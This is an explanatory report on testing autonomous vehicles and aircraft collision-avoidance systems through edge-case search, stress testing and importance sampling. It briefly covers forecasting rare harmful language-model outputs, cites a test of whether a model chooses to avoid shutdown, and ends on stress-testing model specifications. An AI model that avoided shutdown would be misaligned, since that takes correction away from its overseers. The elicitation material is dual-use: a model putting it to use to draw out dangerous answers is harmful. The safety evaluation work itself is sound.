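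A calculation with invented numbers shows that this does not contradict the crash statistics. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in ten, and injures someone in one of every thousand illegal passes. Over 271 million miles, it would illegally pass about 2,700 buses and cause about three injury crashes. Adding three to 182 would barely change the injury rate, but the decision model "the car stops for every school bus with its stop arm out" would be wrong about 2,700 times.

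A company can also find a weakness that does not appear in the crash data. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handled construction sites, although federal data listed no incidents at such sites in Phoenix. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases and minor incidents. Even a dashboard that was not meant as publicity would give edge cases little weight, because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs.

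### Random tests against failure-seeking tests

Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether testers should look for failures or sample inputs at random. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes and try some from each. In their simulations, random testing often did nearly as well, and it can take less work because nobody has to construct the classes. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, showed that partition testing can be better than random testing, equally good or worse, depending on how the failing inputs are spread across the classes.

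Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible inputs cause a failure and testers can run only ten tests. Ten inputs chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including a failing one. Testers could instead divide the inputs into ten classes and test one random input from each, which is called partition testing. If one class contains exactly the ten failing inputs, they are certain to find a failure. If nine classes contain one harmless input each and the tenth contains everything else, their chance falls to about 1%. Partition testing is more likely to find a failure than random testing when the testers have a good idea of where failures lie.

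In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) judged testing methods by how reliable the software is after engineers repair the faults that testing found. By this measure, a method that finds more failures can still be worse if those failures rarely occur in use.

Two hypothetical vehicles each have one fault that causes failures at random in ordinary driving and another that causes a failure every time the vehicle meets a stationary obstacle in thick fog. One team makes 1,000 runs drawn from the operational profile. Another makes all its runs in fog, so it is certain to find the fog fault but cannot find the other one. Engineers repair any fault the teams find.

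| Failures per million runs in use | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| From the ordinary fault | 1,000 | 10 |
| From the fog fault | 10 | 100 |
| Before testing | 1,010 | 110 |
| Expected after random tests and repairs | 378 | 100 |
| After fog tests and repairs | 1,000 | 10 |

For vehicle A, the random tests have a 63% chance of finding the ordinary fault and do much more good, even though the fog team is certain to find a failure. For vehicle B, the random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding the fog fault, and the fog team removes most of the danger. The fog team's advantage depends on guessing the right condition. The conclusion about vehicle A could also change if the ordinary fault only caused a jolt and the fog fault killed people.

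In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) recommend using some tests to check that the system works properly and others to try to prove it wrong. They stress-tested robots by feeding combinations of valid and invalid values into the software. They report that this commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed, but they give no counts.

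Ordinary tests are still necessary when a system passes hard ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined eight openly available autopilots and found that, for most of them, passing a more critical test did not imply passing a less critical one. A vehicle that avoids a car pulling out close in front may still hit one that leaves it more room. Li and colleagues also consider driving on public roads necessary, but ineffective at covering rare incidents.

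### Forecasting rare behaviour from ordinary samples

A company may test a language model on a thousand questions before the model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour that does not appear in the smaller sample. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refuses once may still have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer. Their method uses this chance, which they call the question's elicitation probability, because it is more informative than a single refusal.

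The method estimates this probability for every question in the sample, takes the ten highest values and extends their trend. *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one question in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if *Q* is 0.1% for the top question in 100 and 1% for the top question in 1,000, −ln *Q* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in *n* bring it to 2.05, so the worst of 100,000 questions should have about a 13% chance of producing the behaviour, even though every question in the sample had only a small chance.

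The tests of this method used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and Claude models from 2024. Most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without repeated sampling. Across all the settings, the forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

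In a separate test, researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would choose an undesirable action, such as avoiding a shutdown, in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no sampled set of instructions had made the undesirable action the more likely choice.

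These forecasts help in deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. They also depend on the ten highest values in a particular sample. More importantly, Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the larger set from the same distribution, and did not study changes in users' questions. The method therefore extends typical-condition testing to larger numbers, but its results still depend on the profile.

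Jones and colleagues also compare their approach with searching directly for a bad answer. A search may find one so unlikely that no user would ever see it, or miss a common one by covering the wrong inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate very small probabilities for individual questions by sampling the model's internal activity, and suggests that the forecasts could use such estimates.

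### A thousand runs that leave three models standing

When testing a decision model, the choice of test points can matter more than the number of tests run under typical conditions. At 10 m/s, the three models in the braking example all predict braking at 20 m. Suppose testers consider the distance model 50% probable, the time model 30% and the deceleration model 20%, and that under each model there is a 95% chance that the measured distance will be within 3 m of the prediction.

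The vehicle brakes within that range. To update their beliefs, the testers multiply each model's probability by 0.95, the chance of this result under that model, which yields 0.475, 0.285 and 0.19. They then divide by the total, 0.95, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, which returns them to 50%, 30% and 20%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one model than under another, is 1 for every pair. The combined ratio after a thousand such runs is still 1, so the three probabilities remain unchanged.

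The runs do count against any model that predicted braking at a different distance. If the vehicle never hit the obstacle, they also show with 95% confidence that collisions occur in fewer than about 0.3% of approaches at that speed.

Sampling from a broader profile might distinguish the models by luck. If one approach in 500 takes place at 20 m/s, where the models' predictions differ, a thousand random runs have an 86% chance of including at least one. If only one in 100,000 does, the chance is 1%. The testers would also need to have recorded where braking began. At 20 m/s on a dry road, a vehicle that brakes at 40 m and one that brakes at 80 m both stop in time, so the testers could not distinguish the time model from the deceleration model by collisions alone.

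## Finding edge cases by listing and by search

Testers who sample typical conditions will only test a rare one, such as an approach at 20 m/s, by luck, so they have to choose it deliberately to be sure of testing it. Many of the conditions they choose are edge cases, which are rare or extreme situations that the system may need special handling for.

Engineers use "edge case" to mean an extreme of one factor, such as a vehicle's top speed; an unusual combination of ordinary factors, such as a white lorry in front of a bright sky; or a situation that nobody thought to list. Testers can list extremes and combinations in advance, but they have to search for the unlisted situations, usually in simulation.

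### Extremes of one factor

In boundary-value testing, testers run the system at the ends of each factor's range and slightly to either side. If the braking vehicle is designed for speeds up to 20 m/s, they might try 19, 20 and 21 m/s. Software often goes wrong at such limits, for instance because a programmer wrote "less than 20" where the design called for "20 or less". On a physical vehicle, the steps have to be larger than the measurement error, or the testers can't tell which side of the limit they tested.

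A common version of the method uses five values per factor: the lowest, one just above it, a middle value, one just below the highest, and the highest. Testers change one factor at a time and keep the others at their middle values. That takes 4*n* + 1 runs for *n* factors, or 41 for ten. Running every combination of these values for ten factors would take 5¹⁰ runs, or about 9.8 million.

Very high and very low speeds would be good test cases in the braking example, because the three models' predictions move further apart as speed moves away from 10 m/s in either direction. Extremes help less when the problem occurs in the middle of a range. For example, a camera may work well in daylight and in full darkness with headlamps, but poorly at dusk. Changing one factor at a time also misses any failure that requires two unusual conditions together.

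### Unusual combinations of ordinary factors

Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* describes two accidents that required several conditions to coincide. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In the other, rain, the car's shifting angle and the direction of the sun caused its sensors to miss street signs, lane markings and pedestrians.

Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, and each additional two-setting factor doubles that number. Testers who cannot run them all can use a covering array. A tutorial from NIST (2019), the US standards agency, defines this as a table of tests in which every combination of settings for any *t* factors occurs at least once. Testers can choose *t* = 2 to cover all pairs of settings from different factors, or *t* = 3 to cover all triples.

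The array below comes from Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite*, with invented conditions for the braking vehicle filled in.

| Run | Light | Road surface | Slope | Obstacle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Downhill | Foam | 10 m/s |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Level | Metal | 20 m/s |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Level | Metal | 10 m/s |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Downhill | Foam | 20 m/s |
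| 5 | Either | Wet | Level | Foam | 10 m/s |
| 6 | Either | Dry | Downhill | Metal | 20 m/s |

In any two columns, all four combinations of settings appear somewhere. Five factors form ten pairs, each with four combinations, for a total of 40. Each run covers ten of these, and six runs are enough to cover all 40. Testing every combination of all five factors would take 32 runs.

For the same vehicle, covering every combination of settings for any three factors takes 11 runs. The saving is larger when there are more factors or settings. LogiGear Magazine prints an array that does this for ten on/off factors in 13 runs, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination of all ten. In *Combinatorial Testing*, Bryce, Lei and colleagues describe an online shop with four factors, such as delivery type, that have three settings each. Nine tests cover all pairs of settings, compared with 81 for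 every combination.

A failure in one run also narrows down the possible causes. Suppose only run 4 fails, runs 5 and 6 take place at night, and one pair of settings always causes the failure. Run 4 includes ten pairs, but eight of them also occur in runs that passed, which rules them out. The two remaining pairs are a wet downhill road and a foam obstacle at 20 m/s. Two more runs, each with only one of these pairs, would show which one causes the failure.

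The guarantee covers only combinations of up to the chosen number of factors. None of the six runs puts a metal obstacle on a wet road at night, so the array would miss a failure that needed all three conditions. Each run is also a fixed set of conditions, but many failures depend on the order or timing of events.

Kuhn uses the same idea to check existing tests. Four on/off factors have 24 possible pairs of settings, and in his example a set of four tests covers 19 of them, or 79%. The five untested pairs are places to look for problems.

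Kuhn also applies it to a puzzling result in image recognition. Researchers trained one model to detect aeroplanes in 21,151 satellite images of Southern California, and it did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse on southern ones. Researchers then described the images by 12 features and found that 12% of the pairs of feature values in the northern images never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. The northern model was therefore better prepared for the unfamiliar region, despite training on fewer images. This result comes from a single pair of data sets, and Kuhn describes larger studies as still to come.

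### Situations that nobody listed

Many developers of self-driving cars keep a suite of difficult scenarios that the car must pass after every software change. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that such a suite misses any failure in a scenario that nobody has added to it.

Failures that depend on timing are especially hard to list. In one simulation of a road junction, another car has seven options every 0.18 seconds. It can drive normally, speed up or slow down by a medium or large amount, switch its indicator on or off, or change its intention to turn. Over 20 steps, or 3.6 seconds, it can follow 7²⁰ sequences, about 80 quadrillion.

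A search program runs sequences of events in simulation and uses the results to choose which to run next. It can only test what people built into the simulator, so if the simulator has no plastic bags, the search can't show what a car does when one blows across the road. But it can combine familiar events in an order that no tester had thought of.

Corso and Moss divide this work into three tasks:

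- Find any failure, meaning a set of disturbances in the environment that makes the system break a requirement.
- Find the most likely failure, given a probability for each disturbance.
- Estimate the probability that the system will fail.

Finding some failure is often too easy to be useful. An oncoming car can always swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment and cause a crash that no software could avoid. The most likely failure is a better guide to what needs repair, and its likelihood is an upper limit for every other failing sequence. It does not limit the total risk, because the probabilities of many unlikely failures can add up. A regulator who wants to know the total risk needs an estimate of the overall failure probability.

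### Scoring how close a run came to failure

If a program receives only a pass or fail result for each run, and every run so far has passed, it has no basis for choosing one condition over another. It therefore needs a score for how close each run came to breaking the requirement.

Suppose the braking vehicle must stop at least 1 m short of the obstacle. The score is the final gap minus 1 m, so a negative score means a failure. If the vehicle starts braking 20 m from the obstacle and slows by 7 m/s every second, it needs *v*²/14 metres to stop from speed *v*.

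| Speed | Final gap | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12.9 m | 11.9 | Pass |
| 15 m/s | 3.9 m | 2.9 | Pass |
| 16 m/s | 1.7 m | 0.7 | Pass |
| 16.5 m/s | 0.6 m | −0.4 | Fail |

The first three runs all pass, but their scores show that higher speeds bring the vehicle closer to failure. An optimiser, a program that looks for the conditions with the lowest score, would therefore try a higher speed next.

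When there are many factors, the lowest score nearby may not be the lowest overall. Simulated annealing, one method that Corso and Moss describe, sometimes accepts a higher score to get around this. The program makes a random change to the current conditions and runs the simulation. If the score falls, it keeps the change. If the score rises by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ), so a larger β makes it less likely to accept an increase. With β = 1, a move from 15 back to 14 m/s would raise the score by about 2.1, and the program would accept it about 13% of the time. Accepting some increases lets the program leave a region where every small change raises the score and look for failures elsewhere.

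A requirement with several parts needs a rule for combining them into one score. For example, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. For each moment of a flight, testers can subtract 500 from the horizontal distance and 100 from the vertical distance, then take the larger result. The lowest value over the whole flight is the score, which engineers call robustness. Aircraft that pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically score 30. If the vertical distance were 80 feet, they would score −20, a failure.

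Corso and Moss warn that the quantity with the largest values can dominate such a score. Horizontal distances in aviation run to thousands of feet, so vertical distances may have little effect on the optimiser's search. Testers can put both distances on a common scale, but only if they know the range of each.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, illustrate it with a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing. The car starts 35 m away at 11.2 m/s, and a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1 m/s. The search program controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, while the car's own software drives. The method works as follows:

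1. Testers define the event they want to find, here a collision.
2. They specify how likely each disturbance is, from data or expert judgement.
3. At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the car respond, and returns the probability of the disturbance and whether the event has occurred.
4. The program receives a reward for that step, equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, it receives a large penalty if no collision occurred. Testers can add a smaller penalty for the distance by which the car missed the pedestrian.
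5. The program repeats the run many times and uses reinforcement learning to find the disturbances that lead to the highest total reward.

The logarithm is there because a run's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The run with the highest sum is therefore the most probable.

An example with the disturbance probabilities from the junction study shows why the large penalty is necessary. At each step, the other car drives normally with probability 0.976, makes a given medium change of speed with probability 0.01, and makes a given large change with probability 0.001. The outcomes in the table are invented.

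| Ten-step run | Sum of logarithms | Total if a miss costs 1 per metre | Total with a further penalty of 1,000 for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large speed-up, collision | −7.1 | −7.1 | −7.1 |
| Two medium speed-ups, collision | −9.4 | −9.4 | −9.4 |
| No disturbance, miss by 3 m | −0.2 | −3.2 | −1,003.2 |

The further penalty makes the total for any collision better than the total for any miss. Without it, the uneventful run would have the best total, and the program would learn to leave the car alone. Among the collisions, the one with a single large speed-up has the best total because it is about ten times as probable as the one with two medium speed-ups.

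To learn from its runs, the program has to balance repeating what has worked against trying something new. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences tried so far as a branching tree. At each branch, it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the average total reward after that disturbance, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the disturbance there, and *c* sets how much it explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has visited a branch 100 times. A disturbance it tried 50 times, with an average reward of −8, has a value of −7.7. One it tried only twice, with an average of −9, has a value of −7.5, so the program tries that one again. When it reaches a sequence not yet in the tree, it adds the sequence, completes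 the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update the averages.

### Near mid-air collisions in a prototype

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The researchers received ACAS X as compiled software and could not read its internal state, so their search program chose the starting numbers, or seeds, for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produced the same flight, so the program could return to any earlier point by replaying them.

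In the simulation, pilots followed instructions exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The search controlled how they flew when they were not following an instruction. In two-aircraft encounters, the starting positions came from a statistical model based on radar records of American airspace. In three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds.

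The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The researchers also ran ordinary random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time and found none.

These figures measure how often the search found a failure, and they are far higher than the system's failure rate. In almost six million randomly sampled encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000, about 20% fewer than TCAS. The 82 two-aircraft encounters in which the search found no failure are also hard to interpret, because either no failure was possible from those starting positions or the search missed it.

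Several failures depended on timing. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The pilot's aircraft was then below the other one and climbed towards it. Other failures combined a fast turn by one aircraft with a steep descent by the other.

The search also produced scenarios that pilots would rarely create. In some, a pilot first manoeuvred sharply against the instruction and then obeyed it. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. The reward for likelihood was supposed to discourage such behaviour, but it depends on testers supplying accurate probabilities. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots earlier, so it overestimated how likely sudden manoeuvres are. Lee and colleagues had to review the failures by hand to judge which ones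 mattered.

One of the three-aircraft failures did matter. The aircraft coordinate in pairs to decide which climbs and which descends. In rare cases, each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told them all to hold the same vertical speed. They came together without gaining any vertical separation. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it.

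### Searches that settle on one failure or exploit the simulator

Once a search program has found one way to cause a crash, it is unlikely to look for another. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, describe this as a general weakness of searches that use reinforcement learning. Once the program has learned a route to failure well, their method lowers the reward at the step on that route where the best choice is furthest ahead of the second best. This pushes the program towards alternatives.

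Corso and colleagues try to find the whole range of failures. They calculate *v*(*s*), the probability of eventually failing from each situation *s*, by working backwards from collisions. Their program then chooses each disturbance with a probability proportional to its normal probability multiplied by the probability of eventually failing from the situation it leads to.

Suppose another car drives normally with probability 0.999, and the chance of a collision is then 1 in 10,000. With probability 0.001 it speeds up sharply, and the chance is then 1 in 2. Multiplying the probability of each action by the chance of a collision after it gives 0.0000999 and 0.0005, so the program chooses the speed-up 83% of the time. If it makes every choice this way, each run ends in failure, and the different failures occur in the same proportions as in ordinary driving.

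The calculation becomes much harder as vehicles are added. Each vehicle in the junction study could be in 900 states, so two vehicles had 810,000 joint states and five would have about 590 trillion. For the five-vehicle version, the researchers calculated the risk from each of the other vehicles separately and trained a neural network to combine the results. Their approach found more failures than the baseline methods with both two and five vehicles.

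A search can also exploit faults in the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip too little in a puddle, the program will learn to cause crashes in puddles. Beard and Baheri use several simulators that differ in accuracy and computing time. Their program explores mostly in the fast ones, then discards any failure that cannot occur in the most accurate one. They demonstrated this on a grid of only 16 squares, where the fast simulator did not represent the effect of puddles correctly. The filter cannot catch errors in the most accurate simulator, so testers need a live run to find those.

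### Estimating how often failures happen

Testers can estimate a failure rate from runs that favour dangerous conditions if they give each run a weight. This is called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* in use, and *q*(*x*) the probability with which testers choose them. The failure probability is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all conditions that cause a failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

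*P* = Σ *p*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)], over all failing *x*

The right-hand side is the average of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over runs sampled from *q*, counting each safe run as zero. Testers can therefore estimate *P* by adding up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of the failed runs and dividing by the total number of runs.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 approaches happens in thick fog, and the vehicle fails to brake in a tenth of those and no others. Its true failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If testers make 1,000 runs under typical conditions, they have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If they make half of the runs in fog, they should see about 50 failures. Each fog run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, which is 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Testing under typical conditions would take more than 500,000 runs to match that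 precision.

The estimate still depends on the operational profile. If fog is twice as common as assumed, testers can double the weights of the fog runs without repeating them, as long as they tested enough in fog. They must also give every condition that can cause a failure some chance of selection.

Rare failures in conditions that testers have undersampled can also distort the estimate. Suppose the vehicle also fails once in 100,000 clear approaches, which adds only about a tenth to the true failure probability. The 500 clear runs would almost certainly contain no such failure, but if one occurred, its weight would be 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and it would make the estimate about 20 times too high.

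The ideal *q* would select only failing conditions, in proportion to how often they occur. Testers would need to know the failures already to choose this *q*, so practical methods start with a guess and improve it as failures appear.

In an influential application to road traffic, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around a self-driving car to create dangerous situations (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Most driving is uneventful, so the simulated drivers learn little from it about how crashes happen. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the method removes the stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments that demand action, such as when another driver runs a red light. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient.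 They also ran a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic added by augmented reality.

At the lower figure, 275 million miles of driving would shrink to 275,000. This reduction applies to estimating how often the car would crash in the modelled traffic, so the estimate's accuracy on real roads depends on how well the simulated drivers represent real ones.

More recent work tries to keep the sampling from concentrating on one type of failure. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose each disturbance according to the current situation. They compared this method with ordinary sampling and with the cross-entropy method, an established technique that repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the most dangerous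 runs so far. Each method had 50,000 simulated runs per trial. The table gives the average error over ten trials, as a share of the true failure probability.

| Simulated system | Failure probability | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
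| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or the right. The new method sampled falls in both directions, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one, and its estimate was about half the true value. A search that finds only one type of failure can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

The "true" values came from ten million ordinary runs. For the pendulum, that means about 200 failures and a standard error of about 7%, so this comparison could not detect an error smaller than the new method's 6%. The systems were also much simpler than a commercial self-driving car, and the researchers chose the disturbance probabilities themselves.

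The failing runs can suggest how a system goes wrong as well as how often. The F-16's software first rolls the wings level and then pulls up. In the failing runs, errors in the measured roll angle grew just before the pull-up and delayed it until the aircraft hit the ground. Someone modeling the software's decisions could infer that it waits for the wings to appear level before pulling up, and test that rule directly.

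### When an edge case refutes a decision model

An edge case, like any other test, refutes a decision model only if the system behaves differently from what the model predicted. If a crate falls off a lorry 5 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, all three braking models predict that the vehicle will brake at once and still hit the crate, so the crash is not evidence against any of them.

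The same three-aircraft encounter could therefore refute one person's model and support another's. It would refute the belief that ACAS X always separates converging aircraft vertically, but someone who knew that the aircraft coordinated in pairs could have predicted that three of them might receive conflicting messages.

Testers can search for such contradictions directly by changing the score. Lee and colleagues note that their method can search for events other than failures. In the braking example, the testers allow a tolerance of 3 m, so they can define the score as 3 minus the difference, in metres, between the predicted and actual braking distances. A negative score then means that the test result contradicts the model.

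Suppose they believe the time model, but the vehicle follows the deceleration model. At 10 m/s, both distances are 20 m and the score is 3. At 11 m/s, the time model predicts 22 m but the vehicle brakes at 24.2 m, so the score falls to 0.8. At 12 m/s, the distances are 24 m and 28.8 m, and the score of −1.8 refutes the time model. The vehicle stops safely every time, so a search for collisions would not have reported any of these runs.

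*Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) used a score of this kind to test software that plans an aircraft's route. The software joins waypoints with straight lines and arcs. The length of an arc should equal its angle multiplied by its radius, so Moss looked for routes on which the software's arc length differed from that product by more than 10 feet. The search program varied the waypoints and the wind. It performed much like random sampling for roughly the first 500 of its 5,000 runs, before it began to exploit the failures it had found. Moss suggests that the score was a noisy measure of how close a route was to failure.

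## Finding cases where two systems or versions behave differently

When developers update a system or propose a replacement, testers have to compare the new system with a baseline, usually the one already in use. In differential testing, they run both under the same conditions and look for differences in behaviour. The two will behave alike under most conditions, so testers need a way to find the conditions where they differ.

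Testers may have a decision model that fits the old version and want to know whether it also fits the new one. Suppose the old braking vehicle follows the time model and an update makes it follow the deceleration model. The two versions brake at the same distance at 10 m/s but at different distances at 20 m/s, so the time model does not describe the new version. If they had braked at the same distance at every speed, the testers would have had some reason to keep the old model, but any mistakes in it would have remained.

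Differential testing also helps when nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way to compare language models on a particular application, gives an example from a migration task. One model produced a wrong translation that passed the checks. The researchers found the error only because they tried a second model to save money, and its output for that item differed from the first model's.

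A difference in behavior is easiest to explain when the two systems differ in only one known way. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a language model with itself at different numerical precisions, which determine how finely the computer represents the numbers in its calculations. If everything else is the same, any difference in the output must come from the precision. Differences between releases are harder to explain because a new release usually changes many things at once.

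### What two failure rates leave open

In random sampling, near mid-air collisions occurred in about 174 of every million encounters with ACAS X and 218 of every million with TCAS, the system it was to replace. These rates would be the same whether ACAS X prevented 44 of the TCAS near collisions and caused no new ones, or prevented all 218 and caused 174 in encounters that TCAS would have resolved. Pilots and regulators would want to know about any new near collisions.

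Testers could run both systems on the same random encounters and keep those in which only ACAS X fails. At most 174 encounters per million can be of this kind, so testers would need to run at least 5,700, on average, to find each one. They cannot search for these cases in flight tests either, because developers' flight tests cover only a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology.

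### Searching two simulations at once

In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues extended their method of searching for failures in one system to search for cases where one system fails and another does not. They set up two copies of the simulator that were identical except that one contained ACAS X and the other TCAS. At each step, the search program gave both copies the same random seed, so the pilots and aircraft behaved identically until the two systems gave different instructions. After that, the same seed could produce different movements because the aircraft were in different situations.

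The program's reward has three parts:

- **New system:** a large bonus if the run ends in a near mid-air collision, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not.
- **Baseline:** the opposite, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision or a bonus equal to the closest distance.
- **Likelihood:** the logarithm of the probability of each step, added up over both runs.

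The table shows the total reward for four invented results, with a bonus of 10,000, distances in feet and a likelihood term of −60.

| New system | Baseline | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | Misses by 900 ft | 10,000 + 900 − 60 = 10,840 |
| Misses by 300 ft | Misses by 900 ft | −300 + 900 − 60 = 540 |
| Near mid-air collision | Near mid-air collision | 10,000 − 10,000 − 60 = −60 |
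| Misses by 900 ft | Near mid-air collision | −900 − 10,000 − 60 = −10,960 |

The reward of 540 steers the program towards encounters in which the new system does worse than the baseline, even before the program has found a failure. Testers could instead search for failures of the new system alone and replay them on the baseline, but much of that search might go into encounters in which both systems fail.

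With this formula, after the program has found an encounter in which only the new system fails, it can still raise its reward by increasing the baseline's miss distance. If distances are in feet and nobody rescales the terms, one extra foot adds as much reward as making the scenario 2.7 times as probable. The program may therefore choose a very unlikely scenario in which the baseline has a large miss distance over a more likely one in which it only just succeeds.

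Testers can also steer the search away from failures they already know about. The ACAS X team knew that a collision could happen if a pilot accelerated hard against an instruction, so Lee and colleagues added a strong penalty for those scenarios.

### ACAS X against TCAS

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters, and each search took three hours on one processor. They kept the ten flights with the highest reward from each encounter, 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 contained a near mid-air collision under ACAS X, and those 28 came from only 10 encounters.

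Many of the failures involved an aircraft turning while climbing or descending very fast. In one, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X instructed its pilot to level off, but too late for the aircraft to respond. TCAS resolved the same conflict by instructing both pilots earlier. ACAS X tends to give instructions later to avoid unnecessary ones. In a sample of about 293,000 encounters that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS.

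Late instructions do not fully explain another of the failures, in which TCAS gave no instruction. Two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, and ACAS X told both to level off. They crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. ACAS X then strengthened its original instructions, which now brought the aircraft back together.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed. They found 39 such flights, from 22 of 2,700 encounters. In some of them, TCAS told the pilots to cross in altitude and then reversed the instruction. Because the pilots took several seconds to respond, the aircraft could cross three times before the near collision. The researchers suggest that TCAS was less accurate at estimating the other aircraft's rate of climb or descent, which both systems must infer from altitudes reported in 25-foot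 steps.

The search produced 39% more failures for TCAS, which the researchers found reassuring because ACAS X also did better under random sampling. But flights from the same encounter tend to be similar, so it is fairer to compare the number of encounters. If the search were equally likely to find a failure in either system, and the encounters were independent, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5% of the time.

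Lee and colleagues judged all 28 flights to be rare in operation and do not treat them as evidence that ACAS X is less safe. In one, the aircraft started out flying apart while turning towards each other, and the researchers could not say how they would have got into those positions. They leave it to designers to weigh such encounters against the more common ones that a change to ACAS X would also affect. The evidence that ACAS X is safer overall comes from random sampling, which showed 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions, depending on the set of encounters.

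### Making language models choose between principles

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for questions that twelve language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI would respond to differently. Developers train such models to follow a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. The researchers expected models to differ where a specification contradicts itself or leaves a choice open.

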